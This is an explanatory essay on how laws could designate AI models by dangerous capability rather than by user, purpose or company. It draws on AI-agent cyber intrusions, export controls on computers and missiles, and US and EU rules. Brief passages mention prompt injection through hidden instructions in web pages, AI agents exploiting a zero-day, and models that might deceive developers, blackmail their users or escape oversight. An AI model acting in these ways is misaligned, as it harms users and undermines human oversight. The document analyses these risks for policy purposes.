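# Designating AI models by dangerous capability rather than by user or purpose

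## General-purpose models and the parts of a designation rule

Designation is the decision that a particular AI model falls in a regulated category. Since 2023, the United States and the European Union have both written rules that attach duties such as testing, reporting or early government access to a model because of what it can do, regardless of who uses it or why. These rules address dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause severe harm if someone used them or left them unchecked, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into defended computer networks.

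Rules based on a product's own properties are common outside AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of American consumer law, which limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million. A laboratory can measure lead directly, and testing the same toy a year later will give the same result. The abilities of AI models are harder to measure reliably, largely because of how developers make them.

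### How developers make a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model learns from broad data, can do many different tasks and can go into many products. It is a neural network, which consists of layers of connected simple processing units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and large models have tens of billions of weights or more. For practical purposes, the file that holds the weights is the model, because anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run it.

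The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, divides model development into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the resulting "base model". In fine-tuning, they train it further on a narrower set of examples, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, they reward the outputs they want and penalise the others; for mathematics and computer code, an automatic check can supply the reward. Because nobody writes the model's abilities by hand, developers find out what it can do by testing the finished model on tasks.

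Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. (FLOP per second, which looks similar in print, is a measure of speed.) The EU's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of chips performing 10^18 operations per second would take about 116 days to reach it. Training compute measures the effort that went into a model, and inferring the model's ability from it requires further argument.

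A model's abilities also depend on how it is used after training. Reasoning systems use extra computing power each time they answer to work through intermediate steps. Developers also build "scaffolding" around a model, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a way to plan, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps as an agent. Good scaffolding may therefore let a model complete a task that it fails in a plain chat window, with no change to its weights.

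Most leading developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. This lets them add safeguards, such as refusals, input and output filters, and checks on account holders, to stop users from drawing on abilities the model has. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The developer cannot recall such a model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

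Evaluations are tests of a model's abilities or tendencies. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and a common scoring method, so that models can be compared. Both depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools, further training or more computing time. A model may score low because it is weak or because the testers did not try hard enough, and it may score high because the questions were in its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on pre-release tests do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

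### One skill in the hands of defenders and attackers

Software security is a useful running example. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* how they used a new general-purpose model to look for zero-days, which are flaws unknown to a program's developers. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a paragraph that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model read the code, guessed where a weakness might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a working demonstration. Its finds included a 27-year-old flaw, since repaired, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Zero-days are a cleaner test than published flaws because a model cannot have memorised flaws that nobody had found before.

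A maintainer needs a report of that kind to write a repair, but an intruder could use it to break in. Carlini and colleagues had not trained the model specifically for security work. Its skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made it better at both patching and exploiting flaws. Still, a model can be much better at one than the other for a time. A month earlier, Anthropic had called its previous model far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That model turned a set of known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while the new one did so 181 times.

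*Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a September 2026 intrusion that Amazon's security staff reconstructed. An operator with suspected links to China pointed AI agents at a server program that research teams use to label medical scans. The operator chose the targets and set the goal of gaining control of the machine, and the agents picked the methods. They found an unknown flaw, got a first foothold in about 11 minutes, and took full control of a university's server in a later session. The maintainers merged a fix into the source code in October, but by November 21 there was still no fixed version to install. The work was much the same as in the Anthropic episode, although the software and perhaps the models were different. The instructions differed mainly in that the operator asked for access, while Anthropic's researchers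 had asked for a report.

Developers can treat the two kinds of user differently without changing the model's weights. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected organisations that defend important software, as *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes. In October 2026 it widened a scheme that gives qualifying security professionals its most capable models with fewer blocking filters, so only the filters vary between customers. American officials allowed for this in the 2023 legal category of dual-use foundation models. Under the definition in the *Glossary* of NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, a model belongs in the category even if safeguards try to keep users away from its unsafe abilities.

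### Capability, propensity and risk

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. A model may be able to break into a server but almost never try unless someone asks it to, while a less skilled model may be more likely to go beyond what it was asked to do.

Psychologists' methods for scoring exams can express the difference between ability and tendency mathematically. In the standard model, the probability that a test-taker succeeds at a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a is the sharpness of the transition from failure to success, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half, and more ability always raises it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that tendencies are different because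 too much can be as bad as too little. In their example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), but a very cautious or reckless model misses it. Their formula therefore multiplies two S-curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit, so that success is likely only between the limits.

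Across six families of models, capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either alone. The tests used easy multiple-choice questions and harmless traits, such as a preference for red over blue, so they did not measure a tendency to do harm. The result still suggests why legislators who want a single threshold find it easier to base it on capability. A rule that applies "at or above this level" makes sense for an ability, whereas the right level of a tendency depends on the task.

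Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and both depend on much besides the model. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for companies with the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, has separate lists for the sources of risk. The list of capabilities includes offensive cyber skill, and the list of propensities includes acting without reasonable regard to legal duties. A third list includes the model's access to tools, how the company releases it, the number of users, and the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse it. *Recital 110* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, also links risk to both a model's capabilities and its reach.

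In the medical-imaging case, an administrator who turned on the login, which the program leaves off by default, would have lowered the risk that day without changing the agents' capabilities. Designating by capability is attractive because the category does not have to change each time someone installs a patch. This stability is also the main weakness, because a model can meet the definition even when its actual users and surroundings make serious harm unlikely.

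### The seven parts of a rule

Any rule that designates models by capability has to settle seven things. US Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), illustrates them compactly.

| Part | What it fixes | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal definition | Which models the category covers | "Covered frontier models", at or above a threshold of advanced cyber capability |
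| Trigger | Which models get a closer look | No fixed trigger; developers may bring a model to the government during development |
| Test | How anyone learns what the model can do | A classified benchmarking process |
| Decision rule | Which results count as a yes | A threshold that comes out of the same process |
| Deciding body | Who makes the designation | The Director of the National Security Agency, in consultation with other officials |
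| Duties | What follows from a yes | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners; no licensing requirement |
| Updating | How the other parts change | Agencies must "maintain" the benchmarking process; no timetable |

The definition has to specify what counts as the model as well as which ability matters. This is complicated because one set of weights can have many fine-tuned versions, with different tools and safeguards. Under the EU code, a risk assessment generally covers all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards. A narrower definition would let a developer submit its most restricted version for assessment.

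A trigger is needed because nobody can test every model in depth. The California working group sorted possible triggers by what they describe: the developer (its headcount, for instance), the cost of development, the model itself, or its impact once in use. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, whereas test results require a model and impact data require users. This timing matters because a duty to take care over training data is of little use if the developer learns only after release that it applies. Compute is therefore a suitable trigger, and the working group would use it, if at all, as a low-effort first filter. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly accepts compute thresholds as a pre-screen but rejects them as a way to govern what happens after training. In the EU, crossing the compute threshold already creates a presumption that the model belongs in the category,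 so the trigger also partly determines designation.

A decision rule determines whether a test result leads to designation. The California working group defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares some quantity with a set value. The older Anthropic model produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, so it would meet a rule that requires only one success but not one that requires reliable success. An attacker who can afford to repeat the attempt needs only one success, which is a reason to prefer the stricter, single-success rule where attempts are cheap. Carlini and colleagues made a thousand runs on OpenBSD for under $20,000 in total. A rule that gives only the name of a benchmark and a percentage omits the number of tries, the tools and the budget.

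The California working group cites a New York AI law under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, which led to widespread "null compliance." If an outside body decides instead, it can check an evaluation by repeating it, provided it has access to the model, but confirming a compute figure may require inspecting the developer's computing facilities.

Updating is the last part of a designation rule, but it affects all the others. The working group wants regulators to be able to change the metric as well as the threshold. The scope of some definitions changes even without revision. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. That range of performance narrows when progress slows, so the definition covers few systems in slow periods and many in fast ones. They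 acknowledge this defect and argue that any such line written into law must be open to revision.

### False positives, false negatives and who bears the cost

A false positive is a model that the rule designates although it lacks the dangerous capability, and a false negative is a model with the capability that the rule fails to designate. Even a good test produces both. Suppose ten of 210 tested models are dangerous, and the test flags nine of those ten but also one in twenty of the 200 harmless models. It will flag nine dangerous models and ten harmless ones, so more than half of the designations will be mistakes. These numbers are invented, but the same effect appears whenever the capability being tested for is rare.

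The trigger and the test also fail in different ways. A dangerous model that falls below the trigger is never tested, while a harmless model that meets it goes through one round of testing, which can then clear it. If each stage independently catches nine in ten dangerous models, the two together catch only 81 in 100. That is a reason to set the trigger low, within the limits of what the testers can handle. A low trigger also burdens companies. *AI Act Documents*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes a statement in which the drafters of the EU code's safety chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet its obligations. They worried that a compute figure that once applied to a handful of models might soon become unsuitable.

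A false positive first burdens the developer with staff time, fees and delay. Brundage and colleagues note that small start-ups unable to manage even a light audit might drop a product. Users are harmed too, including, in the security example, the maintainers who would have used the model to find flaws before an intruder did. A false negative mostly harms people who had no part in the decision, such as the university whose server the agents took over. Developers can see how a false positive affects them and lobby about it. The future victims of a missed model do not know who they are, so a regulator will probably hear more about false positives than about false negatives.

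Some disagreements about error rates come from different definitions of an error. Brundage and colleagues define a false positive as an audit too burdensome for the real danger that a company or system poses. By that definition, designating a highly capable model used only by a few well-supervised hospitals might be a false positive. Under a rule that designates by capability, the same designation is correct, and any relief has to come through lighter duties or an exemption. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant exemptions quickly. For the opposite error, where a specialised model scores poorly on general benchmarks but is still dangerous in one field, they suggest additional thresholds for particular risks, any one of which would be enough to designate a model.

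## Drawing the line by user, by purpose or by capability

Governments regulated goods with both civilian and military uses long before they regulated AI models. Some of their rules depend on who receives an item, others on the recipient's intended use, and others on what the item can do. Most working regimes combine these tests, but they differ in which test comes first, and that largely determines which dangers they can address.

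### Users: lists and military buyers

End-user controls are export rules that depend on who receives an item, and end-use controls depend on what the recipient will do with it. The US Commerce Department's Entity List, for example, names foreign companies, institutes and people. An exporter needs a licence to send them goods that another firm in the same country could buy without one. The department's military end-user rule goes further by requiring exporters to find out whether unlisted customers in certain countries serve the armed forces.

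American controls on powerful computers in the 1990s show how such rules work. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a history written for Congress, describes a system that sorted countries into four tiers from 1996. In the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, military and weapons buyers needed a licence for any computer above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second, the measure then used), while civilian buyers needed one only above 7,000. A Chinese missile institute therefore needed a licence for a 5,000-MTOPS machine that a Chinese bank could buy without one.

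The rule depended on the seller knowing the buyer. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor reportedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a weapons research centre of the Chinese army. Russia reportedly evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for the laboratory at Sarov where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. China allowed no American checks after delivery until 1998, and in January 2002 there was a backlog of about 700 inspections. Officials could still partly undo both transfers, because a computer is a physical object that people can inspect and move. The Changsha computer went back to the United States within the year, and after two years of negotiation Russia moved its machines to a commercial computing centre.

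The United States also turned to a user rule after a performance limit had failed. In January 2003 it allowed ordinary microprocessors to be exported freely to most destinations, because mobile phones and personal computers used the same chips. But it added a licence requirement for military buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Once a good has spread that widely, restricting who can buy it may be the only practical control left.

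### Purpose: chemicals and high-risk AI systems

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by purpose. A toxic chemical or one of its ingredients counts as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Diplomats call this the general-purpose criterion. It allows a water company to keep tonnes of chlorine but makes the same gas in an artillery shell a chemical weapon. The criterion also covers substances that the drafters had never heard of. The Soviet-designed Novichok nerve agents, for example, were illegal as weapons for years before the treaty's members added them to its inspection lists in 2019.

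This kind of definition does not go out of date, but someone has to establish intent to apply it. The clause on types and quantities helps, because an inspector can compare the chemicals in a warehouse with what the nearby factory needs. Model weights provide no comparable evidence, because the same file can serve a water company or an army, and one copy can answer any number of requests.

The EU's AI Act identifies "high-risk" AI systems by their purpose. Its Annex III lists uses such as screening job applicants, marking exams, assessing creditworthiness and controlling borders. A system is high-risk if its provider's instructions and sales material show that it is intended for one of those uses. General-purpose models come under a separate chapter. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose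 and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

The Act covers customers who change a system's purpose. A company that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants legally becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the duties that go with it. This can work for an identifiable business with a legal department, but it won't stop someone who uses a chatbot to plan a burglary, because they will ignore those duties.

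Purpose rules can also cover much more than legislators intend. House Bill 1709, which Texas considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected a consumer's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. Its definition of a "decision" included the small steps that lead to a final one. As Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) read the bill in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a firm that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, because it determines who sees the advertisement.

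### Capability: missiles

Seven states founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that it is an informal standard among exporting countries rather than a treaty. Its strictest tier, Category I, covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, and their major subsystems. The *MTCR Handbook*, an American guide, describes a strong presumption that members will refuse to export these items and a ban on transferring the factories that make them. The founders chose 500 kg because a crude first nuclear warhead weighs roughly that much, and 300 km because that is the distance that matters in a compact theatre of war.

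The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) puts space launch vehicles in the same category as ballistic missiles, whatever the buyer plans to do with them, because a rocket that can lift a satellite can also carry a warhead.

An exporter cannot avoid controls by quoting only a convenient range and payload, because the same rocket flies further with a lighter load. In the simplest model, a rocket's final speed is v = u ln(m₀/m₁), where u is the exhaust speed, m₀ is the mass at launch and m₁ is the mass after the fuel is burned. On a flat Earth without air, the greatest range is v²/g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. A hypothetical missile might have 1,000 kg of structure, 2,300 kg of fuel and an exhaust speed of 2,200 metres per second. With a payload of 1,000 kg it flies about 290 km, and a brochure with only that figure would make it look exempt. With 500 kg it flies about 430 km,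 well inside Category I. A clause in the South African Government's version of the missile list requires officials to take account of this trade-off, and the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) still has a section on it.

The members also calculate a missile's range with full fuel tanks on the trajectory that takes it farthest, and disregard outside restrictions such as a limited data link. This amounts to assessing the missile at full ability with its safeguards off. The American definition of dual-use foundation models also disregards safeguards.

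Members have kept the 300 km and 500 kg figures since 1987 but have adjusted how they apply them. The MTCR (2017) describes a looser Category II, which includes rockets and drones that reach 300 km with a smaller payload and leaves exporters more discretion. In 2020 the United States began to treat slower drones that met the Category I figures as if they belonged in Category II, while other suppliers were winning customers.

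### Capability: high-performance computers

The limit on computers was far less durable. Before the 1990s the world had only a few supercomputers, and American firms made almost all of them, so a performance limit easily separated them from other computers. McLoughlin and Fergusson recount that the government then raised the limit repeatedly.

In April 2006 it dropped the unit as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) made this change after an agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that maintain common export-control lists for arms and dual-use goods. The old formula counted short, simple operations that cheap chips performed in bulk, which could overstate a machine's scientific computing power by up to a factor of two. It also arguably understated the power of vector supercomputers,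 which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and mattered more for national security.

The new unit, the weighted teraflop, is trillions of full-precision calculations per second, multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for non-vector processors. A limit of 0.75 therefore allowed about 2.5 trillion calculations per second on non-vector processors but only about 0.83 trillion on vector ones. Later rules raised the limit further, including the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016), a 2017 rule reported by the trade journal WorldECR (2017), and the bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023).

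| Date | US limit on computers | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Exports generally |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Exports generally |
| 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS (military buyers); 7,000 (any buyer) | Third-tier countries |
| Early 2000 | 6,500 MTOPS (military); 12,300 (civilian) | Third-tier countries |
| August 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS (civilian), with a rise to 28,000 announced the same month | Third-tier countries |
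| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Third-tier countries |
| March 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Third-tier countries |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | New unit |
| September 2016 | 12.5 weighted teraflops, up from 8.0 | Control list |
| September 2017 | 16 weighted teraflops | Control list |
| March 2023 | 70 weighted teraflops, up from 29 | Control list |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold between 1992 and 2002, doubling about once a year. Measured in the new unit, it rose 93-fold in 17 years. The states that agreed to the 2023 figure still expected it to leave room for only "a few years' growth". According to the 2006 rule, officials had repeatedly overlooked a 500-MTOPS figure in another part of the regulations while they raised the main one.

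Consumer demand for faster computers did the most to undermine the limit. New desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the figure that had defined a supercomputer in 1992. The 2002 increase was reportedly a response to Intel's new Itanium chip, because a popular server with 32 of them ran at 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the new limit. Buyers could also link permitted computers into a cluster that did the work of a forbidden one, and foreign suppliers could fill orders that American firms had to refuse. Congress's auditors complained that the government was basing the limit on what was on sale, without first working out which military uses it wanted to prevent.

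The limit rose because the old figure had become unenforceable, not because weapon designers needed a thousand times as much computing as ten years earlier. Machines below the limit could still be as useful to a weapons laboratory as before. Engineers designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, and the F-22 fighter with a 958-MTOPS Cray.

The missile figures had several advantages over a measure of computing power. They describe the weapon itself, whereas computing power is several steps away from one. Few civilians need a rocket that can carry half a tonne 300 km. Small missiles also can't be combined to reach farther, while ten small computers can do much of the work of a large one.

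AI models share features with both. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the new American category of covered frontier models with the sensors, lasers and avionics on the Wassenaar lists, and mentions that the government separately made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber skills. A threshold such as "can break into a well-defended network" resembles the missile figures, because it describes a capability that will be just as harmful in ten years. But like computers, models improve quickly, are sold widely and can work together. The wording of such a threshold could probably stay the same for a long time, but the number of models above it would keep growing, and so would the commercial pressure to raise it.

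### Does a general-purpose model defeat the other two lines?

The case for designating models by capability starts from the weaknesses of rules about purpose and users, and each of its premises is partly true. People choose a general-purpose model's uses after its release, so a rule about purpose comes too late. Dangerous users can disguise themselves, so a rule about users misses the people it is meant to stop. Anyone with the weights can copy them, so a mistake in sharing them can't be undone. A model might also do harm without any ill-meaning user, in which case neither rule applies. Capability exists before release and stays with the model whoever runs it.

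**Purpose comes after release.** This is accurate as a description, and Anthropic's flaw-finding model is an example. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that legislators, who are mostly generalists, cannot foresee the uses of a technology that may open new kinds of business and warfare. But chemists also choose the purpose of chlorine after it leaves the plant, and the general-purpose criterion handles this by forbidding conduct, with inspections to support the ban, without deciding in advance who may own chlorine. Late choice of purpose is therefore a problem for rules that must act before release, but much less of one for rules that punish a use or put duties on an identifiable business such as an employer.

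**Users can disguise themselves.** The computer sales to Changsha and Sarov are evidence of this, and an online account is easier to fake than a delivery address. But a company that runs a model on its own servers has a record of what each customer does, which the computer exporters lacked. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* that misuse is far easier to spot afterwards, from an account's hundreds of requests, than by judging each request as it arrives. They also said in 2024 that developers published too little to show how well such monitoring worked. Drawing the line by user therefore has some effect for hosted models but almost none for open-weight ones, where no company sees the requests.

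**Weights can be copied.** Anyone can copy an open-weight model, and the copies cannot be shipped back as a computer can. A hosted model can be copied only if someone steals its weights. The risk of copying is a reason to designate models early, whichever test is used, because designation cannot recall weights that are already public. A capability test has an advantage here because officials can run it before there are any users to examine.

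**Some harms don't require a malicious user.** Ball and Ramakrishnan point to models that might deceive their developers during training or blackmail the people they work for. A user can hardly be responsible for preventing a danger that developers built in by accident and that may be aimed at the user. When they wrote, in July 2025, researchers disputed whether deception in laboratory tests predicted behaviour in ordinary use. These harms depend on a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do. A line drawn by capability covers them only indirectly, on the reasoning that a bad tendency doesn't matter much unless the model is able to do serious harm.

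The argument is therefore persuasive for open-weight models, for decisions that must be made before release, and for abilities that a stranger could use at a distance, but it is weak for an AI hiring tool. It is also incomplete, because before release regulators can observe not only a model's capability but also which company is building it.

### Safety as a property of the surroundings

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in March 2024 (Berkman Klein Center, 2024). They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people use it. For example, a phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link, but the email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so the model could refuse every phishing email only by refusing to write emails at all.

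They also argue that most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist has to ask concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. Even a model that refused every request for false information could help a propagandist, who could ask for accurate news summaries and add misleading context afterwards. The exceptions are outputs that are harmful in any setting, such as sexual images of children.

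Cullen's (2024) direct reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agrees with much of this but objects to the blanket conclusion. It argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that the task is to decide which belong where. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, the safety engineers McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) give the two levels useful names. Traditional engineers assess a product "downstream", in its context of use, for example by considering road layout and weather for a self-driving car. People who work on frontier AI usually look "upstream", at what a model might do in any context.

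Narayanan and Kapoor are most convincing when they argue that a model cannot reliably refuse bad requests that look like good ones. The zero-day searches by Anthropic's researchers and by the intruders in the medical-imaging case support this. But designating a model requires a judgement that it can find and exploit zero-day flaws. The model does not have to recognise a bad request, and nobody has to certify it as safe. The resulting duties may cover access, monitoring or warnings to defenders, all of which are outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to give early warning when models become able to automate a complex cyberattack. Such a warning would be a finding about capability, and a designation rule could attach consequences to it.

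They also ask regulators to count only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. They and their colleagues had earlier judged that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection, but that judgment was about the models of early 2024, well before the zero-day searches of 2026. The method is still sound, and it shows a defect in a fixed capability line, since the hundredth model to cross it may add almost nothing to the danger from the first ninety-nine.

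### Controls on uses and bottlenecks

If the danger comes from a model's surroundings, regulators could protect the points an attack must pass through instead of restricting models. Narayanan and Kapoor call these attack surfaces. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses stop phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. A biological attacker needs raw materials, a laboratory and the skill to grow a pathogen without catching it, which are harder to get than information.

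DNA synthesis is the usual example of a bottleneck. Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialist firms, which can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. A rule requiring these checks would be worth having even if no AI model could help with biology, because it catches dangerous orders from people who used a textbook or a colleague as well as from people who used a model. It also burdens a small industry instead of every chatbot user.

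Screening DNA orders has practical weaknesses. A customer can look for a firm that does not screen, split an order among several firms, or buy a benchtop DNA synthesizer. Protein-design software can propose harmful sequences that bear little resemblance to anything on the screening list, so the people who maintain the screening have to keep improving it. Biology is also unusual in having such a narrow bottleneck. A cyberattack needs no reagents, and the closest equivalent is the repair of vulnerable software, which was slow in the medical-imaging case.

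Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defences away from the model impose a great cost on the rest of society, and that there is no good legal way to make developers share it. Capability tests and these defences still complement each other fairly well. A test can show which bottleneck needs attention and roughly how soon, and guarding that bottleneck well makes an error in the test less harmful.

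### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules based on use miss the dangers they care most about, but they would not regulate by model either. They propose entity-based regulation, which applies to a company because of its own characteristics. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimated in 2025 that five to ten American firms were working at the frontier.

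Drawing on existing law, Ball and Ramakrishnan liken AI to banking rather than medicine. American regulators approve medicines one product at a time, because a drug takes years to develop and does not change once it leaves the factory. Regulators supervise many banks and insurers as institutions, because products change fast and a failure in the firm's own processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

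A rule about models has real gaps, as several of their arguments show. A foreign state could steal a secret training method that a developer failed to guard and use it to build a powerful model of its own. A saboteur on the staff could disable internal safety systems. Two models might be dangerous only when used together, for example if one is a skilled agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and the other has the knowledge but little skill. Dozens of small models working in parallel may match a large one that the rule would have covered. A model rule must also specify when an altered model becomes a new one. Under a company rule, the developer could simply report at regular intervals on any new dangerous abilities in whatever it is training, storing or running.

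They object that using dangerous properties as the trigger gives a company a reason not to look for them, since finding one would bring it under regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a related point a year earlier: a developer gains little from building the strongest possible attack around its own model, because it might learn something that it could not fix. Both points would cast doubt on a designation that relies on developers' own tests, but they are weak arguments against tests that an outside body runs.

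Ball and Ramakrishnan also thought in 2025 that dangerous properties were too unclear to write into a trigger. They may well have been right about deception, but the argument looks weaker now for cyber skill, since a working zero-day exploit is a fairly clear result and Executive Order 14409 defines its category by that kind of ability. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, likewise wants Congress to direct a federal centre to develop a changing definition of frontier models, based on the capabilities relevant to each law's risks.

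They address two objections to their plan. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. They reply that courts and bank regulators have long treated companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few members. The second is that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, made by companies that spend much less. They argue that company regulation would still be necessary, because the most advanced developers would still create distinctive risks, but they concede that it might not be adequate and that for the rest "we do not have any very good answer". They mention limits on possessing powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close cooperation between governments, and they are more comfortable with heavy spending on making infrastructure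 resilient.

This concession matters more for a rule between states than for a domestic one. A government can learn what its own companies spend, but it is less likely to learn what a foreign laboratory spends. A spending limit also doesn't address a cheap open-weight model from abroad, but anyone who downloads the model can test it. Within one country the company approach is strong, and it can be combined with a capability test. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a mixed design in which training one sufficiently large model brings the whole company under the rules. A 2026 proposal in Lawfare takes the company approach further, with a self-regulatory body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer.

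### Harms below the line

A capability line does not cover the harms that weak or simple systems can cause. When Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models, the clear case of added risk was sexual imagery of real people made without their consent, which does not require a frontier model. Phishing needs only fluent prose. An employer can discriminate with a simple scoring program that contains no general-purpose model, and a patient can be harmed by trusting a chatbot with too little medical knowledge. A more capable chatbot might reduce that last harm.

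A line drawn by capability can also miss danger that comes from scale. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system that hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on. An attacker could plant hidden instructions in web pages that the system reads and cause failures across the economy, even if the underlying model could not cause a catastrophe by itself. A rule based on the number of users would cover this system.

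Lowering the threshold until it covers such cases would repeat the history of the computer limit, which by the end of the 1990s was close to covering ordinary office equipment. The harms are also too different for a single threshold to fit. Criminal law already covers some of them, such as identity fraud and sexual images of children, whatever tool the offender uses. For hiring, credit and similar uses, the EU relies on its purpose rules, which will apply only from December 2027. The European Parliament attributes their postponement partly to missing technical standards. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so until the purpose rules take effect, the EU has its capability rules in operation without most of the rules that would deal with weaker systems.

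## The American categories: dual-use foundation models and covered frontier models

The United States has twice created a legal category of dangerous AI models, in October 2023 and in June 2026, both times by executive order. A president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies to use powers Congress has already granted, but a later president can revoke it, which is how the first category ended. Ten days after the second was created, the Commerce Department restricted two models under a different law, which concerns who receives a technology.

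### The 2023 definition, element by element

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a dual-use foundation model by five elements, and a model had to have all five.

A dual-use foundation model had to be trained on broad data. The order has no measure of breadth, so deciding whether data is broad takes judgement, although most cases are easy. A model trained on much of the public internet meets this requirement, and one trained only on chest X-rays does not. A model trained on the genomes of thousands of species is harder to classify.

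The training also had to "generally" use self-supervision, in which the correct answers come from the data itself, so nobody has to label examples by hand. For instance, the model predicts the next word of a sentence, and the software compares the prediction with the actual word. A developer's records show whether it trained a model this way. Practically every large language model starts with this kind of training, so the requirement excludes little.

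The third element was a size of at least tens of billions of parameters, which in practice are the model's weights. Software can count them exactly, but the minimum is imprecise because "tens of billions" could begin at 10 billion or at 20 billion. The fourth element, usefulness across a wide range of contexts, is again a matter of judgement, and again an easy one for a chatbot that writes poems and repairs code.

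So far the definition describes any large general-purpose model. Danger enters only with the fifth element. The model must show high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone must be able to modify it easily so that it does. The order has three examples of such tasks:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
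- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in many kinds of target
- escaping human control or oversight through deception or concealment

The words "such as" come before the list, so other dangers could count too.

Each example calls for different evidence. The weapons example requires measuring uplift, by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. Suppose that 5 in 100 novices complete a difficult laboratory step using a search engine and 15 in 100 complete it using the model (the numbers are invented). The model has tripled the success rate, but 85 still fail. A careful experiment can produce those figures, but someone still has to decide whether they amount to "substantially lowering" the barrier.

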